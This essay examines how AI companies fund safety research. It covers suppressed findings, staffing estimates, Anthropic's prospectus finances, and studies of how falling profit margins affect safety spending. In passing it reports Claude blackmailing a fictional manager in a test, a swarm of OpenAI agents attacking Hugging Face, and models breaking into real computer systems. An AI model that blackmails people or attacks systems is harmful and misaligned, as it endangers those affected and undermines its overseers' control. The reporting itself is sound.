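A result like this threatens Anthropic's business less than Project Mercury might have threatened Meta's, because the scenario was artificial, some competitors' models did nearly as badly, and Anthropic presents itself to customers as unusually careful. Findings about harm to actual users are harder for a company to publish. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million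 weekly users, so that is about 1.2 million people. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their distress, and OpenAI released it while announcing improvements, two months after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company.

In January 2026 researchers at Anthropic and two universities reported on a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which looked for cases where the model might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion. This finding is similar to what Meta is accused of hiding, because it suggests that what customers like may be bad for them. The lead author, Mrinank Sharma, resigned the following month. Scripps News reports that his public letter suggested it was hard to let values govern actions, but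 he did not resign because a paper had been blocked.

According to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic also warns in the prospectus for its stock market listing that AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks, and cites recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of unintended results. This warning is weaker evidence of openness, because American law requires a company selling shares to disclose its main risks, and listing many of them helps protect it from later lawsuits.

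### What outsiders never see

| Case | Not developed | Not published | Research ended | Publicly contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, magnetic recording | Yes, for consumers | Yes | Reportedly | No evidence |
| Exxon, climate | Does not apply | Partly; scientists published some of it | Cut back, with other research | Yes |
| Philip Morris, nicotine | Does not apply | Yes, until 2006 | Yes | Yes |
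| Google, language models | Does not apply | Attempted | No, but both team leaders left | No evidence |
| Meta, Project Mercury | Does not apply | Yes | Yes; reason disputed | Alleged |
| OpenAI, jobs | Does not apply | Alleged | No | No evidence |

We know about these cases because a historian opened an archive, employees talked, or a court made a company hand over its files. Hickman's work took about 58 years to become public, Black's briefing 38, DeNoble's experiments ten and Project Mercury five. The shrinking delays don't prove that companies have become worse at keeping secrets, because a study suppressed in 2020 that will become public in 2050 isn't in the table yet.

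This makes it difficult to compare companies. The number of known cases is

damaging findings × share suppressed × share of those that leak

Suppose dominant companies and competitive companies each make 100 damaging findings and suppress 20 of them. Suppose also that dominant companies face more lawsuits and more reporters, so half of their suppressed findings become public, compared with a tenth at competitive companies. The public then learns of ten cases at dominant companies and two at competitive ones. Dominant companies look five times as secretive, even though both groups suppressed findings at the same rate.

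The calculation also leaves out research that nobody began. A company can avoid having findings to hide by not running a laboratory, or by not studying questions where it expects bad news. For years, American cigarette companies had an understanding that none would test the health effects of smoking on animals in its own laboratories. Meta took a risk by funding Project Mercury that a company less interested in the answer would have avoided, and punishing only the companies that do such research could discourage others from doing it. The Meta settlement partly avoids this problem by giving an independent auditor broad access to the company's information, so outsiders don't have to wait for a leak.

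### Whether dominance makes suppression likelier

Only AT&T was a clear monopoly. Exxon sold oil in a world market, Philip Morris competed with several other cigarette makers, and OpenAI has strong rivals and no profits to protect. Google dominated search, but a federal judge ruled in November 2025 that Meta did not have a monopoly in social networking, because it competes with TikTok and YouTube. These six cases were chosen because they became public, so they can't show how often companies hide bad news, but they do show that companies without a monopoly sometimes hide it.

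Dominance matters most when a company refuses to develop an invention, because refusing protects the old business only if nobody else can sell the new product. AT&T had this protection because it controlled what customers could connect to its telephone network. A company with close rivals gains little by shelving an answering machine, for example, if a rival will sell one the next year.

A company with competitors may have more reason than a monopolist to hide evidence that its product is harmful. Suppose a study would make a tenth of customers want to leave. A company whose rivals sell a close substitute could lose nearly all of them, while a monopolist would lose only those willing to do without the product. Rivals can also expose each other's faults. In the 1950s American cigarette companies advertised that their filters removed more tar than other brands', which implied that smokers should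 avoid tar. But when every brand causes the harm, publicity hurts all the companies, and the cigarette makers cooperated in denying that smoking caused disease.

Competition can also make it more expensive to act on a finding. Under Meta's settlement, teenagers get a default limit of two hours a day, which drops to one hour if YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar steps. Meta's payments also rise if the others join. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) interprets this as a way to reduce Meta's competitive disadvantage if they don't. The difference between the basic and maximum payments is $4.9 billion, or 29 percent of the maximum. A monopolist could have accepted the one-hour limit at once, because its teenage users would have had no other app to switch to.

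## Who pays for safety research inside AI companies

No leading AI company publishes how much it spends on safety research. OpenAI and Anthropic have released findings about harm from their own products, but outsiders have to estimate the cost of such work from job titles, papers and the occasional financial filing. The most useful filing is the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Anthropic had made a net loss every year since its founding in 2021, so it can't have paid for safety research out of monopoly profits. Investors funded the company because they expected very large profits later.

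### Four kinds of safety research

A company's reasons for paying depend largely on who benefits:

| Kind of research | Example | Who benefits most | Company's main motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making products reliable | Training a model to follow instructions | Customers | Sales |
| Meeting the conditions for release | Testing whether a model could help make a weapon | The public | Law, liability and company policy |
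| Long-horizon alignment and interpretability | Finding out how a network reaches its decisions | Possibly everybody, years later | Mission, recruitment and expected future need |
| Findings for outsiders | Measuring how AI affects jobs | Governments, researchers and the public | Reputation, influence and mission |

Reliability research is the easiest to justify to shareholders. In 2022 OpenAI used people's ratings of answers from its GPT-3 language model to train the model further. The method came from alignment research at OpenAI and DeepMind. Raters preferred the answers of a retrained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original, which had 175 billion. OpenAI then used a similar method to make ChatGPT. Competitors also adopted the method, but OpenAI kept much of the benefit because it sold the improved model.

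Companies also do research they need before they can release a model. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tests each new version of Claude for the damage it could do, including helping someone make a biological weapon. State laws can require companies to publish safety plans or report incidents, but companies lobby to change those laws. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticizes Anthropic for circulating a draft federal bill that would stop states from imposing such requirements and override most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York.

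Liability gives companies another reason to prevent accidents, but a limited one. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophe could do more damage than the company could insure against, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint. Suppose an accident would do $5 trillion of damage and the company responsible is worth $1.5 trillion. Research that makes the accident one percentage point less likely is worth $50 billion to society but at most $15 billion to the owners, who can't lose more than the whole company.

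Safeguards can also reduce sales. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, according to The Indian Express (2026). Its revenue for those months was about $33 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), so these customers brought in roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

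Long-horizon alignment research has no obvious customer. Companies fund it partly because many of the people running them believe the work matters, and partly to recruit and keep staff. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic's commitment to safety appears to have attracted some top engineers, and Wiblin argues that companies fear losing staff who conclude that their employer is doing harm. Like the biologists in Stern's study, some AI researchers may accept lower pay for work they value.

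Some long-horizon research becomes useful sooner than expected. After Claude blackmailed a fictional manager in a test, Anthropic's interpretability team looked for patterns of activity in the network that might explain why. Anthropic then made changes and repeated the test, and it says Claude no longer attempted blackmail. The project could count as either basic research on neural networks or fixing a product.

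An accident can also make a neglected subject urgent. Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams reviewed 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found few or no papers on several subjects, including the safety of many AI systems working together, and did not expect the companies to gain much more reason to study them. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives that attack as one of his two main reasons for wanting to slow AI development.

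Research done for outsiders has the largest spillovers. Anthropic publishes an index of how people use Claude across the economy, and it has committed $200 million to working with governments on the economic and social effects of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The commitment equals about 1.2 percent of the company's revenue for the first half of 2026. Governments can use the results without buying anything from Anthropic, so goodwill and influence over policy are more plausible commercial motives than sales.

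### The 20 percent pledge

OpenAI made the best-known public commitment to long-horizon safety research. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured, to be used over four years.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it. Leike left for Anthropic, complaining that "shiny products" had taken priority over safety. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power.

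*AI Safety at a crossroads* argues that OpenAI could no longer keep its promise of computing power for safety research as investment grew and competition increased. This explanation is less convincing because OpenAI had promised 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured in mid-2023, spread over four years, so the amount would not grow with the company. If that computing power was worth $1 billion, the pledge would cost $200 million, or an average of $50 million a year. If OpenAI later spent $5 billion a year on computing, the pledge would account for only 1 percent of that spending.

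The pledge should therefore have become easier to afford. OpenAI was more likely short of processors than money, because any processor the team used was unavailable for ChatGPT or OpenAI's next model. The four-year term also let OpenAI give the team very little in its first year without clearly breaking the promise.

In September 2024 OpenAI set up a smaller group called Mission Alignment, but disbanded it in February 2026, according to 苗 (2026), in *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？*. OpenAI moved the group's six members into research and product teams. That could mean less safety research, or the same people doing similar work closer to the models.

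### Counting staff and papers

In March 2026 the columnist Parmy Olson asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI how many people worked on safety. They declined to say, so she had the research firm Glass.ai search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. She reports in Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* that the firm found 373 people working full-time on safety, or about 3.4 percent of the four companies' estimated 11,000 employees, including 119 at Anthropic. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* puts OpenAI's number at about 200 and xAI's at two or three, which leaves roughly 50 for Google DeepMind.

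Glass.ai used a broad definition that included security staff, temporary research fellows and people who report software bugs for a reward. It probably still missed many employees, because AI companies often give researchers vague titles such as "member of technical staff". Anthropic objected that the estimate of 119 "materially understates" the number of its staff whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called the estimates too low, but none of the three companies gave its own figure.

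Anthropic's objection has some support. In November 2025 CBS News reported that about 60 research teams at the company were identifying threats, building safeguards or studying the economic effects of AI. If only 119 people worked in those teams, they would have averaged about two members each. The two sources probably counted different things. An economist measuring job losses, for example, may count as safety staff under one definition but not another.

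Rapid hiring makes the percentages uncertain too. Anthropic had more than 2,000 employees in November 2025 and about 5,300 at the end of September 2026, so 119 people could be 6 percent of the staff or 2 percent, depending on the date.

Narrower definitions give smaller numbers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 604 people worked full-time on technical AI safety worldwide, including at universities and non-profits. Its figures for some companies rely partly on their research agendas and publications, so it could easily have missed staff whose work was never published.

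Job advertisements are more systematic evidence, but they don't separate safety from other research. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that research of all kinds made up 12 percent of open positions at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI in early March 2026. Sales and related jobs made up 31 percent at Anthropic and 28 percent at OpenAI. Vacancies show where the companies wanted to grow, not how many people already worked in each area.

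I would put even less weight on counts of papers. Google DeepMind delays some papers for competitive reasons, and a company may have good safety reasons to withhold a method for making weapons. The work behind a paper may also range from a month by two people to a year by thirty.

None of these counts includes computing power, which may well be the largest cost. As an illustration, if Anthropic had 119 safety researchers who each cost $1 million a year, they would have cost about $60 million in the first half of 2026. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the same period. If safety research used 1 percent of this, researchers and computing together would have cost about $150 million. If it used 10 percent, they would have cost about $950 million. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI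 risks and informing the public about them, which is compatible with either total.

### What Anthropic's prospectus shows

Anthropic's finances changed very quickly between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026:

| | First half of 2025, $ billion | First half of 2026, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.3 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Operating loss | 2.14 | 0.69 |
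| Total operating costs (revenue plus loss) | 3.30 | 17.0 |
| Share of costs covered by revenue | 35% | 96% |
| Computing as a share of revenue | 201% | 55% |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge that used no cash and so took no money from research. The company recorded the charge because lenders could exchange some of its debt for shares, and that debt rose in value along with the company.

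In early 2025 investors covered about 65 cents of every dollar Anthropic spent. They must have covered more before the company began selling Claude in 2023, so its early safety research depended mostly on investors. By early 2026 customers covered nearly all of its operating costs, and Anthropic made a small operating profit in the second quarter.

Customers may have paid for more of Anthropic's spending over its history than investors did. By the end of June 2026, the company had raised $141.1 billion and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had used about $9.4 billion of investors' money. Its revenue in 2025 and the first half of 2026 was about $21 billion. But spending on computing for customers grew enormously in 2026, and safety research probably did not grow as fast. If so, a larger share of safety research than of total spending dates from the years when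 investors were paying.

Investors also fund part of the staff's wages when a company pays researchers in new shares, because existing shareholders then own a smaller part of the company. Cash figures don't include this cost. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating income was $1.6 billion for the first half of 2026, about $2.3 billion better than the standard figure. Such adjustments usually leave out pay in shares.

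The November 2026 share sale brought in much more. Anthropic (2026) announced receiving $91.6 billion from the public offering, before fees, and another $26.0 billion from a private sale to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Some of Google's search profits may therefore help pay for safety research at a competitor. Much of the money will also go back to Google, because Anthropic has promised to buy at least $114.5 billion of computing from it.

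At the offering price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting stock options and similar claims. If its profits stayed constant, they would have to be $120 billion a year for buyers to earn an 8 percent annual return. If competitors could copy Claude cheaply, they would push prices down and Anthropic could hardly earn that much. So the investors are betting on some lasting advantage over competitors, the kind of bait Schumpeter described.

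The cash gives Anthropic some organizational slack, but less than the amount suggests. Its minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total $269.4 billion over the coming years, about twice the cash it held in June. It must make most of these payments even if customers use Claude less than the company expects.

Anthropic's founders have considerable freedom to spend on safety. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they have 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can appoint a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its shareholders' interests with its stated purpose and the interests of other people it affects. But none of these rules sets a minimum budget for safety research. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help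 humanity* (2026) objects that ordinary shareholders must trust the founders to do the right thing. Similar control at Meta gave fundamental research only limited protection.

Alphabet funds Google DeepMind from its current profits. EA Crux Project's *Frontier Lab Cost Structure* points out that this protects DeepMind from direct market pressure, but that its safety research has no separate budget line. That research is probably a small expense for Alphabet. If it took 5 percent of the £1.1 billion that DeepMind's British company spent in 2024, it would have cost roughly $70 million, or 0.06 percent of Alphabet's operating income. Alphabet could afford many times that, so the safety budget depends on what its managers choose to fund.

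OpenAI depended more on investors in 2026 than either of the others. Its losses grew in the second quarter, while Anthropic made its small profit. OpenAI was seeking new money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Its safety researchers therefore depend on funding from investors who expect future profits.

### Does commercial success pay for safety?

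Anthropic argues that a company has to succeed commercially to do the most useful safety research. The dangers that matter most appear in the most capable models, so researchers need access to those models. Amodei compares research on the weaker models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Building the most capable models costs billions of dollars, which come from customers and investors. A successful company can also push its competitors to become safer, in what Amodei calls a "race to the top".

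Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, titled a September 2026 article "You can't do safety from second place". Shapira (2026) discusses the issue with Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a writer who used to work at the UK's AI Security Institute, in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*. Every company can make Heck's claim, but if they all speed up to do safety research from first place, all but one will still fail to get there, and everyone will have less time for the research.

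Some critics think safety research at these companies does harm. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models also help companies turn them into products. OpenAI's training with human ratings, for example, made language models both better behaved and much easier to sell. The objection applies less to tests for dangerous capabilities, which can delay a release.

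The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to use AI to speed up AI research, combined with an attempt to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. He thought it understated both the danger and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Anthropic has made some sacrifices. It delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to improve protection against theft, and it suspended some cybersecurity tests and riskier training after its models had broken into real computer systems. It also acknowledges that it must release more capable models to win customers and that stronger safeguards can put it at a disadvantage.

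The strongest part of Anthropic's argument is that researchers need access to the best models, though they don't have to work for the company that owns them. Amodei has promised outside evaluators, from organizations such as the non-profit METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic also tested other companies' models for blackmail, so outsiders could have run much the same experiment. But outsiders need the company's permission to study a closed model's internal workings or its training.

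### Philanthropy and government

Outside funders have far less money. A machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki estimates that safety research receives $150 million to $400 million a year worldwide and employs about 1,100 people, 500 of them in governance. Even $400 million would cover only about eight days of Anthropic's computing at its early 2026 rate of spending. The estimate is rough, and the same summary puts spending on AI capabilities at 10,000 times as much, or at least $1.5 trillion a year, which is hard to believe when Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025.

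Individual programmes are smaller still. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, planned to spend about $40 million on a 2025 call for technical safety proposals. The British government announced an initial £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. By comparison, investors have put $8 billion into Safe Superintelligence, which Singh describes as trying to keep safety ahead of its models' capabilities. The same grant pays for much more work on theory, policy and small experiments than on research that requires training a large model.

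Grant-funded researchers can pay to use the leading models, and they can inspect the internals of models whose weights are public. They usually can't inspect a closed model before its release. Governments can get better access. The AI Security Institute, for example, published an evaluation of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. But a company that dislikes the results can refuse to renew a voluntary access agreement.

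Public funding brings other limits on independence. Hastings-Woodhouse left the AI Security Institute after a year to speak more freely. The companies are also creating a standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Such a body could have better access to models than most outsiders, but it would be judging the companies that created it.

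Philanthropy has its own ties to the industry. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, was an early investor in Anthropic. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects employees of AI companies to become a major source of money for AI safety as their employers go public, although he focuses mainly on political advocacy. Anthropic's seven founders together owned shares worth about $150 billion at the offering price. If they gave 1 percent of that to safety research, the $1.5 billion would be almost four times the highest estimate of current yearly funding.

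Those donors might well support research that criticizes their old employers. But much of their wealth would still be in AI shares, so a fall in the industry's expected profits could reduce their donations just when the companies wanted to cut research.

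## What falling margins do to safety spending

AI companies don't publish their safety budgets, so outsiders can't see how safety spending changes when profits fall. Economists have studied the question in older industries by counting accidents and injuries instead of measuring spending. American airlines had more accidents after less profitable years, and companies that were short of cash had more injured workers. But nuclear plants did not become measurably less safe after they lost their regulated prices. The difference seems to depend largely on what an accident costs the owner and whether being careful means stopping production.

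### Airline profits and accidents

The economist Nancy Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. She counted an event as an accident if it killed or seriously injured someone or badly damaged the aircraft. An accident can reduce an airline's profit in the year it happens, so she compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin. In simplified form, her model is

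expected accidents = departures × exp(b × last year's margin + other factors)

The other factors include the average length of flights, the airline's experience and whether it was an Alaskan carrier. The model also allows for changes in technology and regulation that affected every airline in the same year.

The main estimate of b is −0.969. An airline with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation in the sample) could expect about 7.4 percent fewer accidents. At the average rate of the early 1980s, that is 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The standard error is large, so the true effect could be anything from 15 percent fewer accidents to a very slight increase.

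Lasting differences in how well airlines are run can't explain the link between profits and safety. Good managers might both earn profits and keep aircraft safe, even if money itself made no difference, so Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years. The estimate became larger and more precise.

The link was strongest at the smaller airlines, where each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 2 to 3 percent fewer accidents. At the largest airlines, profits had no clear effect. Accidents are too rare to establish that the groups differed, but the contrast is sharper in reports of lesser hazards from 1981 to 1986. Rose suggests that regulators may have watched the largest airlines more closely, or that those airlines could raise money more easily. Either explanation would matter for AI, where the leading companies are rich but no regulator inspects them as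 closely as the Federal Aviation Administration inspects airlines.

A later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 instead found that airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. Each 10 percent deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7 percent lower chance of an accident.

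Cyert and March's theory of targets may explain this. An airline $5 million short of its profit goal can reach it by postponing some maintenance, but one $200 million short can't, so its managers gain little by postponing it. If this is right, safety is most at risk when a modest cut would be enough to meet a target, and a company with large losses may have less reason to make that cut than one that is nearly profitable.

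### Cash and injured workers

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, looked at a much wider range of companies. They linked injury records from individual American workplaces to the accounts of the companies that owned them, from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt was one standard deviation higher relative to its assets, its workplaces had 5.6 percent more injuries the following year, and 6.5 percent more injuries that kept somebody off work for at least a day.

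The link between injuries and cash flow was harder to establish. Companies with more cash flow had fewer injuries, but the relationship disappeared when the two economists compared each workplace only with itself over time. They turned to three events that changed some companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax holiday that let American companies bring foreign profits home cheaply, the financial crisis that began in 2007, and the sharp rise and fall of oil prices during the decade.

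In each case, the study compared workplaces owned by affected companies with similar workplaces owned by others. Injuries generally fell when companies gained cash and rose when they lost it, especially at companies with a lot of debt. The estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would reduce the injury rate by roughly 8 to 12 percent. Something else could have caused the change in any one of the three cases, but a single other cause is unlikely to explain all three because the events affected largely different companies at different times.

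Safety spending is easy to cut because the saving appears immediately, while the harm may take years to appear or never come. Until it does, the cut can look like good management. Most companies don't track their total safety spending. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 employees, and federal investigators partly blamed a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve.

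Lenders can increase this pressure. A company that breaks the terms of a loan often has to give its lenders more say over how it spends money. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplace safety got worse after lenders gained this control. Cohn and Wardlaw, however, cite an earlier study in which companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. They discount it because the sample was small and because a company can save money in ways that injure people without breaking a rule. Debt may still force some managers to run a more disciplined and safer operation.

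### When being careful means stopping work

A fall in prices reduces a company's cash, but it also makes lost production cheaper. Suppose a mine earns $200 on each ton of ore, and a safety check stops work long enough to lose 50 tons, which costs $10,000 in profit. If the price of metal falls and the mine earns $100 a ton, the same check costs $5,000, and managers have less reason to skip it.

Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, separated these effects in American metal mines by using changes in world prices that individual mines could not control. Injuries and violations of safety rules rose substantially when prices went up. When mines received more cash without any change in the value of production, injuries fell. The effect of prices was generally stronger than the effect of cash, so a fall in prices might make a mine safer even while it leaves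 less money for safety.

Accidents and malfunctions stop production at a nuclear plant. Starting in the late 1990s, about half of America's nuclear reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared these reactors before and after their sale with reactors that stayed under price regulation.

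The sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also ran more, which could have created more opportunities for things to go wrong. Another study that Hausman cites found that output rose by 10 percentage points after the sales. Accidents and malfunctions are rare at nuclear plants, so the estimates are imprecise.

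Hausman attributes the result to the money an owner loses during a shutdown. A nuclear plant is expensive to build but cheap to run, so each day of operation is very profitable when gas and coal plants set the market price. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt plant earns $20 above its running costs on each megawatt-hour, or $480,000 a day. A 30-day shutdown then costs the owner $14.4 million. If $1 million of extra maintenance makes such a shutdown 10 percentage points less likely, it saves $1.44 million on average, so the owner should pay for it. A utility that can recover its costs from customers loses less from a shutdown, so it has less reason to prevent one.

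The same calculation shows why lower margins could still be dangerous. If the plant earns only $10 on each megawatt-hour, the maintenance saves $720,000 on average and no longer pays for itself. The plants in the study faced competition but kept large operating margins, so the study can't show what happens when those margins disappear. Hausman warns that the result may not hold for a plant close to permanent closure, whose owner has few future profits to protect.

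Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai later questioned this finding in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*. After correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods, they found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which was not statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded to their criticisms in *Comment* (2019). The evidence for an improvement is therefore disputed, but neither analysis found that selling the plants made them less safe.

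None of these measures can show the risk of a catastrophe directly, and an owner with limited liability would not pay the full cost of one. The owner's fear of shutdown also depends on a regulator with the power to close an unsafe plant. The researcher Bier warns in edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger* that one serious accident would be disastrous for the whole industry, but the owner deciding whether to repair a pump would suffer only part of that loss.

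### Pressure on AI margins

AI companies resemble both the mines and the nuclear plants. Longer testing delays a model's sales, while a serious failure could force a company to withdraw the model or stop training the next one. Lower margins reduce the profit a company loses by delaying a release, but they also reduce the profit it would lose after a failure.

A company can charge a high price for a model only until customers can get similar results more cheaply. In an Associated Press story published by WPXI, Amodei says that the American developers are usually within a few months of each other and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than a year. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so any company with suitable computers can run these models and sell access for little more than the cost of computing. The price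 of a given level of ability therefore tends to fall quickly, even while the newest models stay expensive.

Costs are slower to fall because AI companies reserve computing power years in advance. Anthropic's minimum commitments to its suppliers equal about 15 years of computing at its spending rate in the first half of 2026, and it must pay for most of this even if demand is disappointing. These contracts make sense if sales keep growing quickly, but if customers move to cheaper models, the company has to cut other spending.

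By mid-2026 this pressure had not reduced Anthropic's margins, because its sales had grown much faster than its computing costs.

### An illustrative budget

An invented AI company shows what a fall in prices could do. It has revenue of 100 and spends 55 on computing and 34 on everything else, including 5 on safety. Its profit is 11. If prices then fall by 20 percent, with sales volume and costs unchanged, revenue drops to 80 and the profit becomes a loss of 9. What happens to safety depends on how managers set its budget:

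| Rule for the safety budget | Safety spending before | Safety spending after | Loss after the price fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed 5 percent of revenue | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Whatever is left after other costs | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| The full cost of what is necessary for release | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Giving safety a fixed share of revenue works like the rule Lucent used for Bell Labs. It protects safety work from arguments about what each project is worth, but a fifth of the work is still cut when revenue falls by a fifth. If safety gets only what is left after other costs, the same fall wipes out its entire budget and still leaves the company with a loss of 4.

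Cutting safety alone won't eliminate a company's losses, but it reduces how much the company must save elsewhere. Suppose the company can't reduce its computing bill. To break even while keeping its full safety budget, it must save 9 of the 29 it spends on everything else, or 31 percent. If it cuts safety entirely, it needs to save only 4 of the 29, or 14 percent. With flexible computing contracts, it could keep its safety team and break even by reducing computing by about 16 percent. Long computing contracts therefore put more of the pressure to cut on staff, including safety staff.

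Making safety a condition of release gives the strongest protection, but it protects only the required work. Suppose 3 of the 5 goes to tests before release and 2 goes to research into how neural networks reach their decisions. The company could drop the research and still meet every requirement. The condition also has to apply to competitors, or the company will lose sales to those that skip the tests.

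The example pessimistically assumes that costs stay the same. Prices sometimes fall because models have become cheaper to run. If computing costs also fall by 20 percent, to 44, the company makes a profit of 2. Lower prices can also attract more customers. If usage rises by 25 percent, revenue returns to 100, but the company needs more computing to serve the extra use. If it spent 35 of the original 55 on serving customers, that part rises to 43.75, and profit is only 2.25. In both cases the company stays profitable, but its managers have much less money to spend freely.

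A price war could reduce safety research inside AI companies while making some of it more affordable for researchers elsewhere. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, at the prices customers pay. An outside researcher who used as much would save $480 a day if prices fell by 20 percent.

### What cash reserves can do

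A company with cash reserves doesn't have to choose immediately. If the invented company has reserves of 36 and loses 9 a year, it can keep its full safety budget for four years. Under the fixed-share rule, it loses 8 a year and the reserves last four and a half years. Without any safety spending, it loses 4 a year and the reserves last nine years. Managers who want time for the business to recover can therefore more than double that time by eliminating safety spending.

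Cash reserves are most useful when the fall in margins is temporary. Managers may also cut research before they run out of cash, as American electric utilities did when they expected competition.

Investors can refill the reserve if they expect future profits, so safety spending at a loss-making AI company depends on expected profits as well as current margins. A price war could lower both, because investors who see prices falling may expect smaller profits for years.

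### What the companies changed in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast at the time, so a shortage of money probably doesn't explain the change. The condition about its lead suggests that it was concerned about competition.

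OpenAI slowed model development after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, gives two reasons for the slowdown, the attack and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might be capable of very dangerous cyberattacks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, of models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it made the announcement.

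The Deep View reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told TIME that the slowdown had also moved a significant number of people and amount of computing power to alignment research and monitoring. According to OpenAI, the time its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September, through both new hires and transfers. Growth picked up after the July incident. No other major research area gained as many working weeks. But OpenAI does not give the starting number, and if its whole research staff had grown by 77 percent, safety's share would not have changed.

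Safety monitoring may cost more than the researchers. OpenAI puts its compute overhead at about 20 percent, as reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). The cost depends on how much of the company's computing that overhead applies to. In the invented budget, a 20 percent overhead on half of the computing would cost 5.5, more than the whole safety budget. A company with falling margins would be tempted to monitor less, which outsiders would find harder to notice than layoffs.

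On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted better security and alignment and was not responding to a particular incident. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company also moved more than 100 employees to safety projects, having already moved dozens. Some were senior technical leaders, and the projects included security and monitoring as well as alignment. One hundred employees was about 2 percent of the company's staff in September and nearly equal to one outside estimate of its entire safety workforce in March, although Anthropic disputed that estimate.

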